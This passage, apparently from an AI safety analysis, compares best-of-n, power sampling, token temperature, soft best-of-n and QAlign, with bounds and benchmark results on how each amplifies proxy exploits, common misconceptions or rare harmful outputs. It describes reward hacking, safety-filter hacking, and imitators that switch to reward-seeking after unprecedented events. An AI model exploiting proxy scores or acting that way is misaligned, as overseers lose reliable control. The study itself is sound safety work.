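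In the running example, setting α = 0.5 (a temperature of 2) lowers the stock answer from 1% to 0.01%, leaves exploits at about 0.1%, and reduces the expected hidden cost from 0.011 to 0.0011. But the example leaves out outputs much rarer than one in a million, and a real model gives some small probability to a vast number of nonsensical texts. Suppose we add a trillion such answers with a total base probability of one in a million, or 10⁻¹⁸ each. At α = 0.5 each has a weight of 10⁻⁹, so together they have a weight of 1,000, while all the other answers have a combined weight of about 996. About half of the sampled answers would then be nonsense, roughly 500,000 times the base rate.

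Token-level temperature has the same problem at each step. If a token has a small probability p and only one alternative, a temperature of 2 raises its probability to about √p. A one-in-a-million token becomes a one-in-a-thousand token, and a one-in-a-billion token becomes about 32,000 times as likely. The risk also builds up over a long answer. Suppose each of 500 steps has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a token that ruins the answer, with a single safe alternative. The chance of a ruined answer is 0.05% at temperature 1 and 39% at temperature 2.

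## What sharpening amplifies in practice

Sharpening usually makes small language models more accurate at math and programming, where a program can check the answers. The gains on science questions are much smaller, and some models get worse. Accuracy stops rising at moderate levels of sharpening, and highly probable outputs can be too short to be useful or repeat a common error. The experiments described here measured correctness or a judge's preference, so they are weak evidence about hidden harm.

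### Gains on problems with checkable answers

Karan and Du compared ordinary sampling, sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and power sampling at α = 4. They also tested versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 everyday requests, and its score is the length-adjusted percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers to its own.

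| Model | Task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| | AlpacaEval | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
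| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| | AlpacaEval | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |
| | AlpacaEval | 14.82 | 18.15 | 17.65 | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling in all twelve comparisons and low-temperature sampling in eleven. Its largest lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points with Phi on HumanEval, partly reflects a drop in Phi's programming score after training on math.

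The reported baselines may also be unreliable. The two Qwen models have identical scores on HumanEval and GPQA with ordinary sampling, and later papers repeat these figures. Zhou and colleagues reran the methods on five models and got different baselines. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.9% of MATH500 with ordinary sampling, which makes the gain from power sampling 31.5 points instead of 20.8. Phi-3.5-mini scored 40.5% on HumanEval, which reduces the gain there from 51.9 points to 24.4.

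In these repeat tests, lowering the temperature alone added between 2 and 26 points on MATH500, and Karan and Du's sampler added another 2 to 5. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, low temperature added at most 6 points, and the sampler then changed the score by between −0.7 and +1.2 points. A plausible reason is that higher-probability reasoning contains fewer slips but can't supply a fact the model lacks.

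The faster method that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026 estimates how likely the rest of an output will be. At each step it takes the eight most likely candidates and samples eight continuations of each. Where Karan and Du's sampler was slowest, the new method cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. With Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8% on MATH500, from 39.2% to 79.3% on HumanEval and from 37.6% to 42.9% on GPQA. But DeepSeek-Math-7B did better on GPQA at low temperature (43.0%) than with the new method (36.4%).

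These gains may not come from the power distribution itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers fall well short of sampling from it and succeed by searching for likely outputs. Power-SMC, for example, keeps a population of partial outputs and copies the promising ones. In one run, the final 64 outputs shared only six distinct beginnings.

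A simpler search often did about as well. Talwar and colleagues drew 16 low-temperature answers and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. On MATH500, this scored 77.0% with the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 76.9% for Power-SMC. With the base version, it scored 67.2%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison with roughly equal token budgets. Their sampler, which rewrites outputs from points where the model becomes less certain, beat selection from low-temperature draws in five of six cases. Searching for likely outputs therefore explains much of the gain, but perhaps not all of it.

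### Where accuracy stops rising

In Karan and Du's tests on MATH500, accuracy was highest at α = 4 and changed little above α = 2. Ji and colleagues got their best results at 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8. Karan and Du take their flat curve as a sign that the exact setting matters little, but Talwar and colleagues' diagnostics suggest the curve may be flat because the sampler hardly responds to α. At high settings, the sampler accepts a rewrite almost only if it is likelier than the current text, so raising α further changes little.

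The effect of sharpening also varies widely between problems, which averages don't show. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) reports accuracy for 20 MATH500 problems at α = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy on one problem peaked only at 16, another was already at 100% at 2, and three others did best in between. Choosing the best α for each problem would have beaten a fixed α of 2 by 13 percentage points on average, and a fixed α of 4 by 17. Some of that gap is chance, because the highest of five noisy estimates tends to be too high.

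The same paper proves that, as α grows without limit, further sharpening helps if the most likely correct output is more likely than the most likely wrong one, and hurts if it is less likely.

A program can't observe which outputs are correct, so the adaptive method uses agreement between answers as a substitute. It starts with four answers at α = 4. If the answers that agree with others tend to be more likely, it raises α, and if they tend to be less likely, it lowers α. After at most twelve answers, it takes a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed α. But the fixed method returns one answer without a vote, and in Ji and colleagues' tests an ordinary majority vote over 16 answers scored 78.9%, so voting may account for much of the improvement.

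Agreement can also mislead. In the running example, the power distribution at α = 4 puts almost all its probability on the stock answer, so four draws would almost certainly all be that answer. Because they would agree, the method would have no reason to lower α and would return the misconception. Real models can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hexiang Tan and others on errors that a model consistently repeats when asked again.

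### Log-likelihood is also a proxy

One might argue that temperature scaling has no proxy to exploit because it uses no measure of outcomes. But the power distribution is the solution to an optimization problem with a score in it. As described earlier, maximizing an expected score minus γ times the KL divergence multiplies each base probability by e^(score/γ) before rescaling. If the score is ln p(y) and γ is 1/(α − 1), the result is

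p(y) × p(y)^(α−1) = p(y)^α.

Sharpening uses the model's own log-likelihood as its proxy score. It can therefore exploit any difference between likelihood and quality, but not errors in an external score, because it doesn't use one.

Studies of earlier models found that the likeliest outputs were not always the best. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched for the likeliest output of translation models and found that it was often an empty translation. Each extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1, which favors short outputs. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that year that text chosen for high likelihood tends to be repetitive. In 2020, Hugh Zhang and colleagues found that human ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

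An empty output can be rare before sharpening and common after it. Suppose a model stops immediately with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes 20 tokens, each a choice between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The most likely full text has a probability of about 0.0008, slightly less than that of the empty output. Under the power distribution, the probability of an empty output rises to 5% at α = 2 and 56% at α = 4. Lowering the token-level temperature instead makes an empty output rarer, because stopping is an unlikely first step. At a temperature of 0.25, its probability is about one in a trillion.

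Talwar and colleagues found a modern parallel. Instead of sampling from the power distribution, they trained models to imitate it, using log-likelihood as the reward and raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short outputs and produced no usable result. The instruction-trained version did not collapse, which they attribute to its earlier training having taught it suitable lengths. It scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best result for that model on both. (Their text claims that selecting answers by average log-likelihood did better on GPQA, but their table gives 36.5%.)

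A training run can collapse for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that short outputs dominate the power distribution, but a second result also suggests that they do. When Talwar and colleagues chose among the base version's answers by total log-likelihood, which favors short ones, accuracy on MATH500 was 62.6%, compared with 67.2% when they used average log-likelihood per token. Karan and Du's sampler, however, produced slightly longer answers than ordinary sampling, 679 tokens compared with 600. If Talwar and colleagues are right, power sampling works partly because the samplers fail to reach the power distribution.

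There is less evidence on whether repetition persists. Talwar and colleagues removed the penalties that developers often use to discourage repeated tokens, and they report failures from short output, not loops. But their tasks were math problems and multiple-choice questions, and loops may be more of a problem in long, open-ended writing. On AlpacaEval, the closest of these tests to ordinary use, low temperature helped two of Karan and Du's models and hurt the third. Karan and Du also got better results on this test when they rewrote text at a temperature of 0.5 instead of the 0.25 they used elsewhere.

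### Which errors gain probability

Sharpening works well when correct outputs resemble one another and wrong ones vary. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a model whose most likely answer is correct but that usually answers incorrectly, because its many wrong answers have more total probability. Moving probability toward the most likely answer fixes this. The researchers trained models toward the power distribution and raised the accuracy of single answers by up to 23.0 percentage points on MATH500 and 27.3 on GSM8K.

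Lowering the temperature helps less, or not at all, in models that reinforcement learning has already sharpened. *Sharpen Without Search* reports no gain from lowering the temperature of one such model, although the paper's own method added 4.4 points on MATH500. Ji and colleagues found that a low temperature reduced the accuracy of another, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, from 49.2% to 41.2%.

Sharpening works badly when good outputs vary and one error is common. Yang and colleagues drew eight answers to each problem and combined them, first with equal weights and then with weights proportional to p(y)³, which imitates the power distribution at α = 4. The table shows how much the score changed when likelihood weights replaced equal weights on programming (BigCodeBench), olympiad math (LiveAoPSBench) and university physics (PHYSICS).

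| Model | BigCodeBench | LiveAoPSBench | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B | 24.4 → 22.5 | 34.1 → 15.7 | 23.9 → 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6 → 38.3 | 64.7 → 62.9 | 72.9 → 71.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.4 → 34.8 | 50.2 → 46.4 | 43.2 → 39.3 |

Scores fell in seven of the nine cases. Nemotron scored 15.7% on olympiad math, below even the 21.5% it scored with a single ordinary answer. In a typical problem from one setting, the total probability of correct answers rose from 43.3% to 46.4%. But the leading wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from 13.2 points ahead of its strongest competitor to 7.2 points behind.

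This experiment is a harsh test of sharpening because a single answer can decide the vote among eight. If one answer's log-likelihood is 2 nats above another's, its vote counts e⁶ (about 400) times as much. The results show that likelihood is a poor way to weight votes on these tasks, but they don't measure the accuracy of one draw from the power distribution.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains why correct answers can lose their combined support. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. Power sampling treats each combination of reasoning and answer as a separate output, so different lines of reasoning that reach the same answer compete with one another. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that reach each answer before sharpening.

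In the running example, suppose we count the million sound explanations as one answer with a probability of 0.989. Squaring the totals lowers the stock answer from 1% to about 0.01%, whereas squaring the probabilities of individual outputs raises it to 99%. Grouping outputs this way protects only against errors that are less common than the correct answer. If a model gave the same misconception 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time, squaring the totals would raise the misconception to 69%.

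### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can show whether sharpening makes answers more accurate, but not whether it also introduces flaws that the tests don't cover. A program could pass all of its HumanEval tests, which average 7.7 per problem, and still have a security flaw. None of the experiments above measured common misconceptions or unsafe answers separately, and most used models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

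Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could amplify hazardous knowledge or biases as effectively as it amplifies reasoning, and they recommend using it only on models with prior safety filtering or instruction training. They did not measure this risk. The covariance rule suggests that sharpening could make harmful responses either more or less common. If a model nearly always refuses dangerous requests in a few standard phrases, sharpening should make refusals even more common, but it should make a familiar set of harmful instructions more common if that is the model's most likely response.

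A higher average can also hide errors that have become more consistent. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. After sharpening, it always gets the same 75 right and the other 25 wrong. Its accuracy has risen from 50% to 75%, but repeating a question no longer reveals whether the answer is unreliable.

The evidence on math suggests that existing samplers don't go this far. When Karan and Du drew many answers to each problem, power sampling found at least one correct answer about as often as ordinary sampling. In a test by Ji and colleagues, 62.5% of answers were duplicates under power sampling, compared with 83.3% after reinforcement learning. Talwar and colleagues trained models that lost more variety as α rose, although mild sharpening (α = 1.5) increased the chance of finding at least one correct answer across many attempts.

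Even the protection against errors in an external score depends on how developers trained the model. If they trained it to do well on a reward model, it may already assign high probability to answers that exploit the reward model's flaws. Lowering the temperature could then make those answers more common, even without using the reward model.

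## Separating the score from the selection rule

Best-of-n and temperature scaling differ in which score they use and in how they turn scores into probabilities. Best-of-n uses an external score and returns the highest-scoring of n draws. Temperature scaling of whole outputs, which gives the power distribution, uses the model's own log-likelihood and reweights every possible output at once. Either score can be combined with either selection rule, which gives four methods.

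| Score | Return the highest-scoring of n draws | Multiply each base probability by e^(score/γ) and rescale |
|---|---|---|
| External score | Best-of-n | Optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning |
| Log-likelihood | Best-of-n by likelihood | Power distribution |

The rule in the last column is exponential reweighting with strength 1/γ, so a smaller γ moves the result further from the base distribution.

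In the running example, suppose the external score is 1 for exploits and 0 for all other answers, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. With γ = 0.36, e^(1/γ) is about 16, which makes exponential reweighting comparable to best-of-16.

| Method | Stock answer | Exploits | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1% | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Best-of-16, external score | 0.99% | 1.59% | 0.026 |
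| Reweighting by external score, γ = 0.36 | 0.99% | 1.58% | 0.026 |
| Best-of-16 by likelihood | 14.9% | 1.37% | 0.162 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 99.0% | 0.001% | 0.990 |

The choice of score affects which error grows most, and the selection rule affects how much that error can grow. The stock answer is the model's most likely output in both of the last two rows, but best-of-16 can't make it more than 16 times as likely.

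### Sharpening as reinforcement learning with a different reward

Training with human feedback usually aims for the highest expected score minus γ times the KL divergence from the base model. Tomihari and Sato include a short proof that exponential reweighting is the unique optimum. Let r(y) be the score of output y, let Z be the sum of p(y)e^(r(y)/γ) over all outputs, and let π* be the reweighted distribution. For any distribution q,

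(expected score under q) − γ × KL(q, p) = γ ln Z − γ × KL(q, π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the only optimal distribution.

With ln p(y) as the score, this optimum is the power distribution, and the strength 1/γ equals α − 1. Sampling from the power distribution at α = 4 therefore gives the same result as reinforcement learning, if optimized perfectly, with γ = 1/3 and the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. The optimum of ordinary training with human feedback has the same form, but the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Token-level temperature solves this problem exactly only when it produces the power distribution.

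The proof needs Z to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that Z is always finite if the set of outputs is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so the power distribution exists for every α above 1. But log-likelihood has no lower limit, so the power distribution has no useful cap that holds for every base distribution. In the earlier 100-token example, the most and least likely outputs differ by about 220 nats in log-likelihood.

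### Best-of-n by likelihood

Best-of-n can also sharpen the model's distribution, using the model's own probability as the score. The program draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest probability under the model. The proof of the cap works for any score, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied this method in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback. They start from the observation that evaluating an output can be much easier than finding a good one. Computing the probability of a given output is easy, but they prove that finding the most likely output is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model.

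They tested the method on seven models and six sets of questions in math, logic and science, with up to 50 draws per question. It beat ordinary sampling in every pairing of model and task. Results were mixed against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, though every model improved on at least one task. Accuracy usually leveled off after 10 or 20 draws. In the pairings they examined, correct answers tended to have higher likelihoods than wrong ones, though less clearly on the logic questions.

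More draws sometimes reduced accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop with Llama-3.2-3B to a weak base model whose likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school math, the method picked short answers that left out the step-by-step reasoning. Scoring by average log-likelihood per token or by agreement on the final answer generally produced larger gains. Both alternatives keep the cap of n if the program returns one of the n drawn outputs.

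The same researchers prove that best-of-n returns a most likely output with probability at least 1 − ρ once n reaches

ln(1/ρ) / (base probability of that output).

In the running example, the stock answer has a base probability of 0.01, so 300 draws are enough to return this misconception 95% of the time. The cap of 300 still holds, but it no longer protects against an error this common. In the 100-token example, the most likely text has a base probability of about 0.00003, so by the same formula, returning it 95% of the time takes about 113,000 draws. Best-of-16 by likelihood returns that text at most 0.04% of the time, while the power distribution at α = 2 returns it 29% of the time.

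Best-of-n selection by likelihood is also more sensitive to small differences in likelihood than the power distribution is. Each exploit in the running example is about 1% more likely than each ordinary answer. Best-of-16 uses only the ranking, so one exploit beats any number of ordinary answers in the same batch. If each exploit were slightly *less* likely than an ordinary answer, best-of-16 would almost never return one. The power distribution barely distinguishes the two, and would need an α of about 230 to make an exploit ten times as likely as an ordinary answer. Huang and colleagues identify the same problem in reinforcement learning with log-likelihood as the reward, where training needs extreme precision to separate two outputs with nearly equal likelihoods, while best-of-n only needs to draw both.

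They also trained models to imitate the most likely of 50 draws. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on competition math, 12% on logic questions and 2% on grade-school math. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which makes the method look better than it is. The trained models also performed worse than direct selection, and the cap on best-of-n doesn't apply to them or to other imitations of it.

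### Exponential reweighting by an external score

Under exponential reweighting, the probability ratio of an output is e^(score/γ)/Z. If the scores span a range of width R, Z is at least e^(lowest score/γ), so every ratio is at most

e^(R/γ).

The expected hidden cost is then at most e^(R/γ) times its base value, by the same argument as for a quantilizer. With R = 1, this bound is 2.7 at γ = 1 and 16 at γ = 0.36. A developer can guarantee a bound of n by setting γ to R/ln n. The bound may be loose when many outputs score well. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, no output at γ = 0.36 becomes more than about 3 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

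Unlike the cap for best-of-n, the cap for temperature scaling depends on the scale of the score. Doubling every score without changing γ squares the cap. A few extreme scores can also widen the range of scores enough to make the cap useless.

If the score has no upper limit, an optimum may not exist. Suppose the probability of a score above t is e^(−t) for every positive t. For any γ of 1 or less, Z is infinite, and the expected score minus the KL penalty can be arbitrarily high. With heavy-tailed scores, the case that Kwa and colleagues analyzed, this happens at every γ. Even when Z is finite, the ratio of the reweighted probability to the original may have no upper limit. At γ = 2, for example, the exponential scores give a valid distribution, but the ratio is e^(score/2)/2. Clipping the scores to a fixed range before reweighting would bound the ratio.

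For normally distributed scores, Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive a value of γ at which reweighting produces roughly the same typical score as best-of-n. By their formula, γ is about 0.62 standard deviations for 16 draws and 0.32 for 1,024, so drawing more samples resembles lowering γ. However, best-of-n's scores bunch together as n grows, while the spread under reweighting stays the same as γ falls.

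The two methods also differ in how much more likely they can make an output. At the γ that matches best-of-16, reweighting makes an output scoring five standard deviations above the mean over 800 times as likely, and one scoring ten standard deviations above it over two million times as likely. Best-of-16 can make any output at most 16 times as likely.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) combines the two rules. The program draws n outputs from the base distribution, scores them, and chooses one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/γ). If three candidates score 1, 0.5 and 0, and γ is 0.5, it returns them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as γ approaches zero, while a large γ makes the choice nearly uniform, so the result is close to an ordinary sample from the base distribution.

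The cap of n survives. The paper derives the exact probability of returning output x, which is

n × p(x) × average of [e^(r(x)/γ) / (e^(r(x)/γ) + the sum of e^(score/γ) over n − 1 other draws)].

The quantity in brackets is the chance of choosing x from a batch that contains it, so it can't exceed 1. If the scores also span a limited range, we can strengthen the bound. Writing M for e^(R/γ), the bracket is at most M/(M + n − 1), and the ratio is at most

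nM / (M + n − 1).

This never exceeds n or M. At n = 16 and γ = 0.36, the cap is about 8.3. In the running example, the method then returns exploits 0.8% of the time, half as often as best-of-16.

With γ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches exponential reweighting as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

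(1/n) × sinh²(1/(2γ)),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. At γ = 0.36, about 350 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats. At γ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 550,000.

The paper claims that the rate of 1/n can't be improved in general, but it can be in a simple case with two equally likely outputs. One output scores 1, the other scores 0, and e^(1/γ) = 3. Reweighting returns the better output with probability 0.75. Soft best-of-2 returns it with probability 0.625, because it always does so when both draws are the better output (probability 1/4) and does so three quarters of the time when the draws differ (probability 1/2). The divergence is 0.035 nats, while the paper's formula for such cases gives 0.125. With 100 draws, the true value is about 0.00001 and the formula gives 0.0025. The divergence here shrinks roughly as 1/n², so the upper bound is correct but loose.

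If C is the largest factor by which exponential reweighting raises any output's probability, soft best-of-n's expected score falls short of the reweighted distribution's by at most a fraction (C − 1)/(C − 1 + n). For C = 16, this bound is 48% with 16 draws and 1.5% with 1,000. Since n draws can't make any output more than n times as likely, closely approximating a distribution with a large C takes many draws.

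*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports a simulation with equally likely outputs in which the method's KL divergence from the base distribution stays below a theoretical bound except at the two extremes, plain sampling and best-of-n, where it equals the bound. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a misleading score with up to 80 draws and found that a suitable γ reduced overoptimization while keeping a good trade-off between score and KL divergence.

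The number of draws can also be chosen at random, as one plus a Poisson count with mean μ. The largest ratio is then μ + 1, the average number of draws. A random number of draws therefore preserves the guarantee if it doesn't depend on what the draws contain.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also considers an idealized score that averages the scores of independent tokens. With this score, the number of complete outputs needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with their length, so the paper favors selecting smaller pieces. Suppose each of 100 tokens scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Best-of-16 on whole outputs raises the average score from 0.5 to about 0.59, while best-of-2 at every token raises it to 0.75. But best-of-2 also makes each good token 1.5 times as likely, and these ratios multiply across the output, so text in which every token scores 1 becomes about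 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely.

### QAlign

QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, approaches the reweighted distribution by revising a single output many times. It starts with an ordinary sample and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current output.
2. Let the base model rewrite everything after that position.
3. Accept the new version with probability min[1, e^((new score − old score)/γ) × old length/new length], and otherwise keep the old one.

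With γ = 0.5, a rewrite of the same length that scores 0.5 lower replaces the current output 37% of the time. The length term corrects for the number of positions where a revision can start in each version. Like Karan and Du's power sampler, QAlign is a form of Metropolis–Hastings, but it uses an external score instead of likelihood. The base model's probabilities cancel out, so QAlign works with models that return only text. Each revision regenerates half the output on average, so it takes less computation than a fresh sample, but the revisions must run one after another.

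A larger n keeps pushing best-of-n toward the highest score, while more revisions bring QAlign closer to a fixed distribution set by γ. That distribution can still be bad. In the running example with γ = 0.1, exploits have a 96% probability under it, and extra revisions only bring QAlign closer to that rate.

If the scores span a range of width R, the current output has a cap of e^(R/γ) after any number of revisions. The base distribution gives each output at most K times its probability under the reweighted distribution, where K is Z × e^(−lowest score/γ). A revision leaves the reweighted distribution unchanged, so this inequality continues to hold after every step. The probability of output x is therefore never more than K times its reweighted probability, which equals

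e^((score of x − lowest score)/γ) × p(x).

The cap may be very large in practice. Faria and Smith used γ = 0.5 with a general-purpose reward model. If the model's scores spanned just 5 units, the cap would be about 22,000.

In their tests, QAlign also took a majority vote over all the versions, or chose the version most similar to the others for open-ended tasks, instead of returning the current output. Choosing among T + 1 versions this way can raise the cap by a factor of up to T + 1. The table shows accuracy with 1,024 samples per question from Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Weighted voting weights each independent sample by e^(score/γ).

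| Task | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |

QAlign did best on all five tasks, averaging about 67%, compared with 53.5% for best-of-n. A majority vote without any reward model reached 62.3%, so much of QAlign's lead over best-of-n may come from voting. Best-of-n also drew far more samples than it could use well. In a separate test on GSM8K with a reward model trained for math, best-of-n beat QAlign at moderate amounts of computation and got worse only at larger amounts.

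TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat false beliefs that many people hold, much like the stock answer in the running example. It was the only task on which majority voting did worse than best-of-n. The difference is only 1.6 points, from one model, but its direction is what we would expect, because majority voting picks the answer the model gives most often, while an external score can give a common mistake a low score.

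## What must be true of the base distribution

Best-of-n is safe only if the base distribution's total expected harm is well below 1/n of what we can tolerate. Temperature scaling is safe only if each harmful output is less likely than each acceptable one. Evidence that people rarely do harm supports the first condition but not the second. The first condition can still fail if the base distribution imitates people imperfectly.

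### Total harm and individual likelihood

Write H for the base distribution's expected hidden cost and L for the highest expected hidden cost we will accept. Best-of-n is sure to stay within L if

n × H ≤ L.

If L is one in 1,000 and n is 16, H can be at most one in 16,000. A q-quantilizer needs H ≤ qL, the same condition with 1/q in place of n. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post on sequential decisions, incorporates the assumption by scaling costs so that the base distribution's expected cost is at most 1.

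A developer can test this condition by sampling. If none of N random outputs is harmful, the rate of harmful outputs is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so it takes about 48,000 clean outputs to support a bound of one in 16,000. Whoever inspects the outputs must also be able to recognize the harm, which the proxy score by definition misses.

A learned safety filter doesn't remove the need for a safe base distribution. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives an example with one safe output and one unsafe output of base probability ε. The filter passes both, and the unsafe one has the higher proxy score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it is drawn. If ε is 0.001, this happens 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 95% of the time with 3,000. If the filter rates safety from 0 to 1 and gives the unsafe output 0.5, just enough to pass, its root-mean-square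 error under the base distribution is only 0.016, because the unsafe output is so rare.

For temperature scaling, suppose each output has a hidden cost of 0 or 1. Under the power distribution, the odds of a harmful output are the base odds multiplied by

(average of p(y)^(α−1) over harmful outputs) / (average of p(y)^(α−1) over acceptable outputs),

where both averages weight outputs by their base probabilities. Harm becomes less common if this ratio is below 1. That is certain for any α above 1 if every harmful output is less likely than every acceptable one. Without such a clean separation, the answer depends on the averages, and it can change with α.

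The total rate of harm doesn't determine this ratio. Suppose people give a harmful answer once in a million times, always in the same words, and otherwise give one of a trillion equally likely acceptable answers. Forty independent choices between two synonyms produce about a trillion wordings. The harmful text has probability 10⁻⁶, and each acceptable text about 10⁻¹². At α = 2 the ratio is a million, and the power distribution returns the harmful text half the time. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million.

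### One action in many wordings

If an action has a total probability of P and m equally likely wordings, its weight under the power distribution is

m × (P/m)^α = P^α / m^(α−1).

At α = 2, splitting one wording into 100 equally likely ones divides the action's weight by 100. The action's total base probability stays the same, and so does the limit under best-of-n. The table shows this for the stock answer in the running example.

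| Wordings of the stock answer | Base probability of each | Total base probability | Total under the power distribution, α = 2 | Limit under best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 99.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1% | 50.5% | 14.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 1% | 0.01% | 14.9% |

Varying the acceptable answers has the opposite effect. Suppose each ordinary answer in the third row ends with one of 100 equally likely closing remarks. The power distribution then returns the stock answer 48% of the time instead of 1%, although the model is no more likely to be wrong.

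Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests. A model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC", so that a wrong option with a single common wording gets the highest probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of all wordings of the listed answers minus the probability of the listed wordings alone. According to the paper, the competition is harmless when the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. This condition can hold for one-word answers, but it fails for long texts because almost all the probability lies outside any short list.

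Token-level temperature is less sensitive to wording because it does not account for variety after the current token. It therefore penalizes a harmful action less for its varied endings when the action always begins the same way.

### How imitation error enters the bound

The base distribution in these guarantees is the model, not the people it imitates. One measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. If the total variation between the model and people is δ, and no output costs more than 1, the model's expected cost is at most the human cost plus δ. The bound for best-of-n becomes

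n × (human cost + δ).

If the expected harm from human behavior is one in a million, the imitation error δ is 0.01, and n = 16, the bound is 0.16. Almost all of it comes from imitation error, which contributes 10,000 times as much as human behavior does. To lower the bound to 0.001, δ would have to be about 0.00006.

This is a worst case in which all the error falls on harmful outputs. Much of the error might be clumsy phrasing or an unusual choice of topic, but total variation doesn't distinguish these from dangerous mistakes. The error can do more damage under temperature scaling, because if it fell on a single harmful text, the power distribution could multiply that text's probability by as much as it multiplies the stock answer's.

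Training to predict text reduces the KL divergence from people to the model, which is the log ratio of human to model probability, averaged over human outputs. If people never do a certain thing and the model does it with probability e, this divergence is at least −ln(1 − e), or about e when e is small. A model with a divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore do the thing about 1% of the time. Over a 200-token output, 0.01 nats averages 0.00005 nats per token.

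The guarantee for best-of-n depends only on the model's own outputs, so developers can measure harm in those outputs instead of estimating δ. But the measurement applies only to prompts like the ones they tested, and imitation is least reliable in situations the human data doesn't cover.

### Behavior that nobody demonstrated

An ideal imitator has to give some probability to things people would never do, and an optimizer can exploit this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about agents that maximize a reward within a limited KL divergence of an imitator.

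The Bayesian imitator considers every program that might be generating the human behavior. It gives each program an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then shifts weight toward programs that predict the data well. Any program that predicts people well can be modified to behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and to pursue maximum reward afterward. Both versions predict all past data equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give the switch to pursuing reward a probability of at least roughly 1/2^Δ once the event occurs.

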